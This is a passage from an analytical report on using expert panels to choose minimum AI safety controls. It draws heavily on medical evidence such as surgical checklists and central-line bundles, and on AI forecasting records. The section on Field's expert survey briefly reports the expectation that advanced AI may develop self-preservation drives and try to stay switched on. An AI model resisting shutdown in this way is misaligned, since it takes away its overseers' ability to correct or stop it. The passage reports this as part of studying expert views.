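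Fretheim and colleagues doubt that results from such tasks carry over to guideline panels, and there are good reasons to doubt that they carry over to AI controls. Jupiter's diameter has a correct value. Some people guess too high and others too low, so pooling the guesses cancels much of the error, though not a mistake that everyone shares. A panel that votes on output filters has to predict how well they will work and then decide whether the protection outweighs the drawbacks. The moon exercise is a little more like a policy choice, but it is scored against other experts' opinion, so it can't show whether that opinion is correct.

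One study came closer to practice by comparing guideline statements on low-back pain from an informal process with those from the RAND/UCLA method. The statements were "qualitatively similar", though some of the formal ones were more specific. More specific statements would be useful for AI, where panels have mostly rated very general ones, but the study doesn't show that either set of statements helped patients.

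### Heart patients whom a panel would have treated

Doctors often go against expert criteria. In an Ontario study reported by Cardiovascular Business, more than 30% of suitable candidates for coronary revascularisation did not have it, while almost 50% of patients classified as uncertain or unsuitable did. Either the criteria or the doctors were wrong about many of these patients, and the obvious way to find out which is to track how such patients fare.

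In a British study, *Underuse of coronary revascularization procedures in patients considered appropriate candidates for revascularization* (Hemingway, Crook and colleagues, 2001), nine experts rated from 1 to 9 how appropriate bypass surgery and angioplasty (widening an artery with a balloon) were in various clinical circumstances. The researchers followed patients after an X-ray of their heart arteries and compared those who then had one of these procedures with those who had only medical treatment, such as drugs.

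The panel rated bypass surgery appropriate for 1,353 patients, but 26% of them had only medical treatment. Hemingway and colleagues found that these patients died or had a heart attack at about four times the rate of those who had the surgery. The margin of error was wide, from about 2.8 to 5.9 times, but even the low end is a large difference. The patients who had only medical treatment were also more likely to have chest pain.

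This is encouraging for relying on a panel, but the patients weren't randomly assigned to surgery. Surgeons may have turned down the frailest patients, who were more likely to die with or without an operation, and this probably explains part of the large difference. It is less likely to explain all of it, because outcomes tracked the panel's ratings across the nine-point scale.

In *Underuse of Coronary Revascularization Procedures*, a letter to the journal, Modest (2001) asked what the panel's criteria were based on. RAND/UCLA panellists normally read a review of the evidence before they rate anything. If trials had already shown that surgery helps a certain kind of patient, a panel that agreed was mostly passing on the trials' findings, and the study would test the trials as much as the experts.

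### Hospitals that did what the list said

Hospital quality measures are closer to a minimum set of controls because they are a short list of things every hospital should do. Since 2004, nearly all American acute-care hospitals have taken part in the Hospital Quality Alliance, a partnership of public and private bodies. It began with ten measures: five for heart attacks, such as giving aspirin on arrival, two for heart failure and three for pneumonia.

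In *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (2006), Werner and Bradlow asked whether hospitals that scored well on these measures had lower death rates. Using data from 3,657 hospitals, they compared those at the 75th percentile with those at the 25th, adjusting for how ill the patients were.

*Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) reports small differences in death rates between high-scoring and low-scoring hospitals. For heart attacks, the 30-day death rate was 1.1 percentage points lower at hospitals that scored well on all five measures than at hospitals that scored badly on all five. For pneumonia the difference was 0.3 points, and for heart failure there was no significant difference.

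An effective practice can produce only a small difference in death rates between hospitals. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 20% to 16%. If one hospital gives it to 95% of patients and another to 85%, their death rates will be 16.2% and 16.6%. Once nearly everyone follows a list, scores on it are a poor guide to who is safest, even if the list is saving many lives.

A Harvard team that studied the same measures reported a result that sounds better, but the two teams' findings are closer than they look. According to the Commonwealth Fund, high scores were associated with 7% to 15% lower odds of death. If a condition kills 10% of patients, a reduction of that size in the odds means that 8.6% to 9.4% die instead, a difference of about one percentage point.

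Werner and colleagues also used the trials behind each measured treatment to calculate how much death rates should have differed between hospitals if only those treatments mattered. For most heart attack measures, the actual difference was three times as large. Hospitals that reliably give aspirin probably also do many unmeasured things well. If so, a low-scoring hospital that started giving the measured treatments but changed nothing else would close only about a third of the gap.

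A comparison of AI companies could mislead in the same way. If companies with all ten controls had fewer incidents, that might be because careful companies are more likely to adopt the controls. A better test would track companies before and after they adopted the controls and compare them with similar companies that didn't, much as researchers have tried to do with care bundles for sepsis.

### Recommendations that lasted

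Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took the strongest recommendations, those that say doctors should do something, from eleven heart guidelines published between 1998 and 2007. They then looked for each one in the next edition to see what later experts had done with it.

The new editions kept four-fifths of the 619 recommendations, downgraded or reversed 9.2%, and omitted about 11%. They kept about 90% of the recommendations backed by several randomised trials, so they must have kept less than four-fifths of the rest. Recommendations based on consensus opinion were the least likely to be kept, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

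A recommendation's survival is only a rough sign of benefit, since a later panel can repeat an earlier panel's mistake, as doctors did for decades when they blamed ulcers on stomach acid. A downgrade doesn't prove that the old advice was harmful, either. Health Data Management's *Trials-Based Cardiac Best Practices Stand Test of Time* reports that new studies seldom caused the downgrades. Many may instead have come from experts interpreting the existing research differently, which is partly a problem of reliability. Still, advice based on opinion seems much more likely to change when different people review it.

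Panels do not necessarily make fewer strong recommendations when they have less evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* covers heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024. In the fields with the weakest evidence (heart rhythm disorders, congenital and valve disease, and general cardiology), only 3% to 9% of recommendations had top-level evidence behind them. Yet only the heart rhythm guidelines made fewer of the strongest recommendations than guidelines in other fields. Readers can therefore infer little about the quality of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation alone.

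In medicine, expert agreement was most trustworthy when several trials had already tested the specific treatment being judged, and less trustworthy when experts relied mainly on their own opinions. For most AI controls, experts also have to rely mainly on their own opinions. A panel might agree about these controls as strongly as cardiologists do about aspirin, but that agreement would be much weaker evidence that the controls work.

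### How well AI experts have forecast progress

Nobody appears to have checked a panel's ratings of AI controls against the harm that followed. The closest substitute is experts' forecasts of AI progress, which researchers can score. In other fields, group forecasts are often accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some areas where the consequences were especially large.

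Most groups have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the famous Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems.

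The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since mid-2025, also underestimated how fast AI would progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. OpenAI published its solution less than a year later.

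Other surveys asked about more specific abilities and risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* covers 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most with some experience in AI. The standing panel's latest scored forecast is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

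| Question | Who answered | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 tournament | Experts 8.6% likely, superforecasters 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | Biology and biosecurity experts | Most said after 2030 | Happened by April 2025 |
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking test, in 2025 | 421 forecasters | 62% | 82% |
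| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in 2025 | 421 forecasters | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025 | 421 forecasters | 30% likely | Happened |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Standing panel, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The 421 forecasters were almost exactly right about mathematics but underestimated hacking and biological risk, two of the dangers that a minimum set most needs to cover. They may have done well on FrontierMath partly because half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Todd, who belonged to the standing panel and was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted only 32% on the same test by the end of 2026, a score that AI passed a year early.

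In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

### Where the experts expected too much

Experts have also made the opposite mistake, overestimating how many novices would succeed at laboratory work with help from AI models. In mid-2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete all three tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, and the difference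 between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Virologists were the least accurate, with a median prediction of 40% for the AI group. Superforecasters came closest with 16%, although the groups were too small to be sure of this ranking. Models have improved since the trial, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

The virology test and the laboratory trial make it hard to justify correcting experts' forecasts with a simple rule. Experts expected AI to take longer than it did to answer difficult questions about laboratory work, but then overestimated how much it would help a beginner do that work. Raising every estimate to make up for past caution would have improved the first forecast and made the second worse. Todd also notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

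### What forecasting errors mean for choosing controls

To judge whether a control will be enough, experts have to estimate what models will be able to do while the list is in force. The value of a control against a dangerous ability is roughly the probability that models will have the ability, multiplied by the harm the control would then prevent. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. If they were equally doubtful about a dangerous ability that models later gained, experts would put the value of a control against it at about a quarter of the right figure, and superforecasters at about a tenth. The control could then miss the consensus threshold even if everyone knew exactly how well it worked.

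Controls on the list may also be too weak. Panellists might accept a filter that lets through one dangerous answer in a hundred because they expect those answers to be of little use to a novice. If a much more capable model arrives the following year, the same failure rate could allow far more harm.

The biorisk study shows how organisers can partly avoid this problem. Experts estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. With that AI capability, the estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies kept their model weights private and protected their models against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would together remove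 almost nine-tenths of the added risk.

Most of these experts' forecasts for the virology test were at least five years too late. But their estimate of what the safeguards would do assumed that models already had a certain ability, so it could be right even though the forecasts were wrong. The mistake would have done damage only if someone had used "after 2030" as a reason to delay the safeguards. A minimum set could avoid this by requiring a control as soon as a model reaches a stated level of ability. Nobody has tested the estimate, and it could still be wrong for other reasons, such as too much faith in protection against jailbreaks.

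Some controls, such as incident reports and protection for model weights, make sense whatever models can do, so a panel could be right to include them even if it was badly wrong about next year's models.

The record also doesn't show that the people with the most accurate recent forecasts should choose the controls. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with views about long-term risks to humanity. By Todd's count, company leaders were the closest on recent progress, so a panel would benefit from asking them what next year's models will be able to do. But they would also have to pay for the controls, which is a good reason not to let them choose.

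## How the choice of panel shapes the result

Keeping company leaders off the panel would deal with one bias, that of members who stand to gain or lose from the result. Organisers can also slant the list, often unintentionally, through whom they invite. Some invitees will refuse or drop out, and those who stay may think differently from those who don't. The members may also all have missed the same thing, however honest they are. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for the others. Publishing members' shareholdings doesn't make up for the people who never replied, and a higher response rate won't help much if everyone who responds learned from the same few teachers.

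### Who is invited and who replies

If organisers pool all the scores, the result depends on how many panellists come from each group. Suppose 90% of safety researchers and 50% of product engineers rate a control as critical. A panel of 60 researchers and 40 engineers would give it 74% support, enough to pass a 70% threshold, but a panel of 40 researchers and 60 engineers would give it 66%, and it would fail. Organisers could weight the groups, but Williamson and colleagues point out that the right weights are hard to determine and that no guidance exists.

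Patients are reportedly more likely than health professionals to rate an outcome as essential, so a panel with more patients will tend to produce a longer list. Patients or other affected people took part in only about a quarter of the 287 health surveys that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed. Mixed panels also tend to agree on fewer points than uniform ones, so a high level of agreement may partly reflect how similar the panel members are.

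The usual check on dropouts compares scores, so it can't account for people who never started, who are often the larger loss. In a survey on bowel cancer surgery, 36% of the invited patients and 31% of the invited professionals completed the first round. Of those, 90% of the patients and 80% of the professionals completed the second. Reporting only the second-round figures would make the panel look far more representative than it was.

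### Rating one's own work

*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared individual panellists and 30 that compared groups. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than doctors who don't. People whose work will be judged by performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than others are. The review found little general evidence that panellists' characteristics other than specialty affect the result, and no clear pattern between countries.

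*Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) gives an idea of how much the choice of panel affects the result. The researchers split a nine-member RAND panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, into its three vascular surgeons and its six other doctors.

| Judgement | Cases rated | Surgeons' average (out of 9) | Other doctors' average |
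|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery is appropriate | 782 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Surgery is necessary | 221 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

The gap is wider for "necessary", the rating that matters more for a minimum set. A one-point difference would matter most for cases near the cutoff of 7. The median on a panel of nine is the fifth-highest score, so if five surgeons rated a case 7 or higher, the median would be at least 7 regardless of the other four scores. But this is one panel with only three surgeons, and rating hundreds of cases doesn't increase the number of surgeons sampled.

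*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter et al., 1995) found a difference in the same direction between two whole panels rating spinal manipulation for low back pain. One panel had nine chiropractors, and the other had nine members, some chiropractors and some medical doctors. Both panels called manipulation inappropriate more often than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel was more likely to call it appropriate.

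Money may not explain all of this. A surgeon earns fees from operating, but she also sees patients recover, knows which risks she can manage, and probably chose her specialty because she believed in it. The studies can't separate these explanations. Similarly, a firm that sells AI red teaming will probably rate it highly, and a developer's staff will probably give low ratings to controls they could fail in an audit. Either group may be biased, better informed than everyone else, or both.

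*The Effect of Panel Membership and Feedback on Ratings* (Campbell, Hann and colleagues, 1999) reports an experiment in which some panellists rated measures that could be used to judge their own work. British family doctors and health care managers rated 240 possible indicators of the quality of family doctors' care, and the managers gave significantly higher ratings than the doctors. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see either the whole sample's scores or only those of their own profession. Those who saw the whole sample's scores moved their ratings towards the other profession's.

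### When one group sees another's scores

*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) later tested this kind of feedback on core sets, using surveys on bowel cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery. After round one, the researchers randomly assigned patients and professionals to see either their own group's scores or both groups' scores, shown separately. Everyone then scored the items again. A group kept an item if its scores met the usual 70% and 15% threshold.

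| Survey | Scores shown | Items | Kept by both groups | Dropped by both groups | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | Own group | 46 | 10 | 20 | 65% |
| | Both groups | 46 | 10 | 24 | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | Own group | 34 | 16 | 12 | 82% |
| | Both groups | 34 | 17 | 15 | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer | Own group | 29 | 11 | 8 | 65% |
| | Both groups | 51 | 14 | 26 | 78% |

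Agreement between patients and professionals was higher in all three surveys when they saw each other's scores. The oesophageal comparison is the weakest, because participants there received different questionnaires depending on which scores they had seen. In the other two surveys, nearly all the extra agreement was about what to leave out. In the bowel cancer survey, patients and professionals agreed on ten items to keep whichever scores they saw. This slightly weakens the case that feedback will win wider support for important controls.

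Participants who saw both groups' ratings changed no more of their scores than those who saw only their own group's. In most groups about half the scores changed with either kind of feedback, but the direction of the changes differed. *Core outcome set development* (Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues, 2013), an early report of the oesophageal trial, shows that the kind of feedback affected professionals more than patients. Professionals marked 21 items as important when they also saw patients' ratings, and 16 when they saw only their colleagues'. Patients marked 18 when they saw both groups' ratings and 20 when they saw only other patients'. In the bowel cancer survey, however, the kind of feedback affected the patients' list more. For patients, 22% of items passed under one kind and failed under the other, compared with 4% for professionals.

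Some of the changes are easy to understand. In round one, patients gave passing blood an average score of 7, and professionals gave it 5. In round two, 79% of patients who saw only other patients' scores rated it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' scores. Other changes have no obvious explanation. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed more highly than patients did, yet patients who saw this were less likely to call it essential than patients who didn't. With around 40 patients in each arm, some of these differences are probably due to chance. For about a third of the items that switched, the two arms were less than five percentage points apart.

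A fourth trial found no clear effect. In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues surveyed patients and professionals on 79 outcomes for prostate cancer. They showed participants either their own group's scores, both groups' scores separately, or both groups' scores combined. The two groups already agreed on at least 84% of outcomes in round one, so there was little room to improve. When asked why they had changed a score, about half of those who answered said they had had time to reflect, and a third mentioned other people's scores.

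Feedback therefore seems to matter most where groups start far apart, which is where a panel on AI controls would need it. Brookes and colleagues recommend showing every group's scores separately. This is sensible if the aim is a list that everyone can accept, but less clearly right if the aim is a correct list. A patient who lowers her score for passing blood because surgeons rate it as less important may be withdrawing the information the organisers invited her to give.

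### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose 25 experts each judge whether a filter will work, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time. This gain in accuracy is the best argument for having a panel, but it requires each expert to be right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time, which is less often than any single member.

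The argument also needs independence. Let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if one person's mistake tells you nothing about another's and 1 if they all make the same mistake. If each expert's estimate has an error variance of *v*, the average of *n* estimates has a variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting these equal gives

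*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is the number of independent experts whose average would be just as precise. For 25 experts with a correlation of 0.3, *m* is 25/8.2, or about three. Three independent experts who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority about 65% of the time, barely better than one expert alone. The formula is exact only for averages, so for votes it is a rough guide.

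| Correlation between errors | 25 experts are worth | 250 experts are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 250 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 11.4 | 18.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If experts' errors correlate at 0.3, adding another 225 people of the same kind to a panel of 25 makes the result hardly more accurate. A larger panel still makes the result more repeatable, but it may repeat a shared mistake. Inviting people who make different mistakes helps far more. If organisers add 25 experts from a second field whose errors also correlate at 0.3 with one another, but not at all with those of the first 25, the 50 together are equivalent to about six independent experts, compared with 3.2 for 50 experts from one field.

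Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for judgements about AI controls, and 0.3 is only an illustration. The true figure is unlikely to be close to zero, because many AI experts trained in the same few departments, work for the same few companies or take grants from the same few funders, and read the same news about the same models. Their past forecasts also suggest that their errors are correlated. Most groups expected too little progress, whereas independent errors would have been more evenly split between too little and too much.

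A Delphi survey adds to the correlation between panellists' answers, because after the first round they have seen the group's scores. First-round scores better show what each panellist thought independently, so organisers should publish them.

### What divides AI experts

AI experts can disagree about risk even when they share technical training. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees future AI as a tool that its owners can control, and tends to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". The other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation, and wants more caution.

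The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
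| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry staff were the least likely of the three groups to call safety work a waste of time (last row). That doesn't fit with reading the first row as self-interest, even though people in industry have the most to lose from alarm about their products. Academics, who mostly don't sell AI systems, were also much closer to industry than to the safety researchers on nearly everything.

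Field attributes the respondents' differing levels of concern to their familiarity with AI safety ideas. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Similarly, 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because people worry once they understand the arguments, or equally because worried people go and read them. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each group could learn from the other.

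The survey also shows how much recruitment can matter. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, and the average response to the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.13, which indicates slight agreement. Giving the three groups in the table equal weight would lower the average to 2.80, or slight disagreement. A panel deciding whether to include controls against catastrophes could therefore lean either way depending on who was invited. These figures are rough because only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

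Drawing experts from two clusters is better than drawing them from one, in that the two groups probably make different mistakes. But if experts' clusters determine their answers, a panel of 50 may contain little more than two opinions, and the vote will depend mainly on how many panelists come from each cluster.

### Changing how votes count

Separate thresholds for each group, as in the neonatal survey, stop a large group from outvoting a small one but give every group a veto. Developers would be the most likely to use it, given the finding that people are critical of criteria that apply to them. A control with 95% support among auditors, researchers and users would fail if only 65% of developers backed it. Separate thresholds also make the result depend more on chance. If 75% of the wider pool supports a control, a single panel of 50 would pass it 84% of the time, but four such groups would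 all pass it only about half the time.

Affected users on the panel are likely to make different mistakes from the specialists. Most can't judge whether a filter will stop an attack, and they may propose measures that nobody can carry out. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, collected the public's ideas for reducing harm from generative AI in the media. One was that governments should take legal action against news organisations that spread fake news. The public gave this 5.8 out of 7 for agreement, but at least one of the experts who assessed costs judged it legally or technically unworkable. Both groups favoured publishers being open about using AI in their stories, which the public gave 7 out of 7 and the experts put in the cheapest category.

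The choice of controls depends partly on how much weight the public's preferences get. Barnett and colleagues scored each combination of measures by adding its expected reduction in harm to its public support and subtracting its cost, with an adjustable weight on each. For political manipulation, a computer program searched the roughly two billion combinations of 31 possible measures for high-scoring ones. With equal weights, it chose a few low-cost, popular measures. With more weight on reducing harm, it chose a long and varied list. The harm estimates came from a language model trained to imitate the public's ratings, so they reflect what people think would help, not what actually would. Someone still has to choose the weights, and an ordinary panel does so implicitly whenever it decides how many users to invite.

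Another option is to give more weight to experts who have been right before. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer calibration questions to which the organisers know the answers. For each question, they give a range they are, say, 90% sure contains the true value. Experts score well if nine in ten of their ranges contain the true value, and better if the ranges are narrow. An expert whose ranges contain it only four times in ten is overconfident and may get no weight. The organisers then use these scores to combine the experts' estimates on the real question.

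Weighting experts by their past accuracy on calibration questions suits predictions such as how often a filter will fail next year, but the calibration questions are hard to choose. Using the mathematical olympiad would have given AI experts more weight than superforecasters, while using the trial of novices in the laboratory would have given superforecasters more weight than virologists. There are no close calibration questions for catastrophes that have never happened. Past accuracy also doesn't show whether a safeguard is worth the nuisance it causes, so organisers can use the method to weight predictions but should not use it to weight the final vote.

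### Putting interests and dissent on record

Disclosing interests takes little effort, and it is much more useful if organisers also publish the scores by type of employer. Readers can then recount the vote without the developers' staff, or without the auditors, and see which controls would no longer make the minimum set. Disclosure doesn't correct the result by itself, but excluding everyone with an interest would also exclude much of the field's knowledge, since about half the respondents to one survey worked at AGI labs. A disclosure form limited to shares and consulting fees would also miss most of what divided the surgeons from the other doctors.

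A record of dissent would show disagreement that a threshold hides. Suppose 75% of the panel score each of two controls 7 to 9. For one control, everybody else gives a 6. For the other, 14% of the panel give a 1 because they think it will make systems less safe. Both pass the usual rule. Sinha and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of scores for this reason, but only seven of the 15 surveys they reviewed did so for the final round, and none gave the results for every outcome in every round. The objection to recording dissent is that it doesn't change the list. It also misses dissenters who gave up and left the panel, and a score of 1 without a reason gives readers little help in judging whether the dissenter was right.

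### AI on the panel

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, propose small panels of senior experts who work with a language model. They first gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the questions from six published consensus projects, on subjects such as concussion and high blood pressure, and told it to use only public evidence from before each project. The model matched the published conclusions on 95% of items. It then agreed in direction, if not in strength, with a new panel of six clinicians on 19 of 20 questions about insomnia. In two further studies, on fitness training, panels of six experts working with the model reached some form of consensus on over 90% of items.

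This could make a panel much faster, which matters when models change within months. But the 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model had probably been trained on some of the published conclusions or on articles repeating them, and an instruction to ignore them is a weak safeguard. Matching an earlier panel also shows only that the model is a good substitute for that panel, including its mistakes. If the model learned from the same literature as the human members, its errors will correlate with theirs, and ten copies of it would add little more than one copy would.

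Both researchers did the work at Google and tested Google's model, which is also a conflict of interest. That matters little for insomnia, but if a model voted on AI safety controls, a developer's product would help decide which rules the developer has to follow. Using models from several rival companies would reduce this problem, except for controls that all the companies would rather avoid. It would be safer to give the model no vote and have it collect the evidence for and against each control before the panel votes, listing its sources so that panellists can check them.

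## Whether smaller sets protect: medicine and cybersecurity

A minimum set leaves out most of the candidate controls, so its supporters need to show that this loses little protection. Protection here means the amount of harm a set prevents. Suppose a group of companies would have 100 serious incidents a year with no controls, 40 with a short list and 30 with the full list. The short list prevents 60 incidents and the full list 70, so the short list keeps about 86% of the protection. The loss seems much larger when described in terms of the incidents that remain, because companies that follow only the short list have a third more of them than they would with the full list.

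If *N* is the harm with no controls, *S* the harm with the short list and *F* the harm with the full list, the share of protection that the short list keeps is

(*N* − *S*) / (*N* − *F*).

Measuring how much protection a short list retains requires outcomes with no safeguards, with the short list, and with the full list, and researchers rarely have all three. Most studies compare a short list with existing practice, which usually includes some safeguards already. They can show that the short list helps, but not how much protection people lose by leaving out the rest. Studies that directly compare a short list with a longer one are much more useful for judging a minimum set, but much harder to find.

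### The surgical checklist

Surgical teams go through the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Its 19 items include confirming who the patient is, asking about allergies and counting the sponges. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* describes how Haynes and colleagues tested the list in eight hospitals in eight countries. Their study, published in 2009, compared patients treated before and after the hospitals introduced it. The improvement was so large that the WHO estimated worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

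A much bigger test came from Ontario, where from July 2010 the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with one afterwards, using data on 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations.

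| Outcome | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Deaths among patients admitted to hospital | Not separate | 1.71% before, 1.58% after |

The fall in Ontario's death rate could easily be due to chance. The figures are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they don't show that the checklist is useless. If the fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients in the later period. But the study rules out an effect close to the halving of deaths in the first eight hospitals. Ontario's many minor operations can't explain the difference between the two studies, because patients admitted to hospital there had about the same death rate at the start as those in the first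 study.

One possible explanation is that Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape found such figures hard to believe, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist compulsory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Compared with earlier patients, the odds of death were 77% lower when the team had completed the whole list, but no lower when it had completed only part. Urbach and colleagues warn that much of this difference is probably due to selection, since a team trying to save a patient who is bleeding to death has no time for a checklist.

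Another possibility is poor training. Ontario didn't require formal team training, while most of the other studies with large effects had combined a checklist with extensive team training. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals had used some educational programme or special effort to introduce the list, so this explanation holds only if the training was weak. One of the successful studies used a much longer set of checklists that followed patients from before the operation until they went home. A longer list may therefore protect better, but the study didn't compare its checklists with the 19-item list.

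The first study may also have overstated the benefit. Staff tend to work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. If each had published separately, the six would probably have attracted more attention. A later randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals did find fewer complications with the checklist, but *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found no consistent improvement.

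The most worrying part for a regulator is that Ontario's policy would have looked like a complete success if judged by the share of hospitals using the list.

### The central-line bundle

A central line is a tube doctors put into a large vein, often in intensive care, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In Michigan, Pronovost and colleagues picked the five practices with the greatest likely effect and the fewest obstacles from much longer national guidelines. Staff had to wash their hands, cover the patient with a full sterile drape and wear sterile clothing, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove lines the patient no longer needed.

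The 2006 results were even more striking than the surgical ones. The average infection rate fell by 82%, from 7.7 per 1,000 days of central-line use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*

The programme included more than the five items. Hospitals also put the supplies on one cart so that staff didn't have to search for them. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, unless it was an emergency, and each unit regularly received its own infection figures. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the list and how much from nurses' authority to enforce it. The study also had no control group.

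England copied the programme between 2009 and 2011 under the name Matching Michigan, with groups of hospitals joining at different times. The infection rate in adult intensive care fell from 3.7 to 1.48, but it was already falling and did not fall faster after staff received the training. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care also fell, although the programme could hardly have prevented those. The English researchers concluded that their result was probably part of a wider improvement in hospital hygiene.

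Clean skin and sterile drapes may still help prevent infections. English hospitals had already been under pressure to reduce infections and were probably doing much of what was on the list, so making the list official added little. Their starting infection rate was about half of Michigan's. The same list can have a large effect where practice is poor and almost none where it is good, even if every item on it works.

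### Finding out which parts of a sepsis bundle matter

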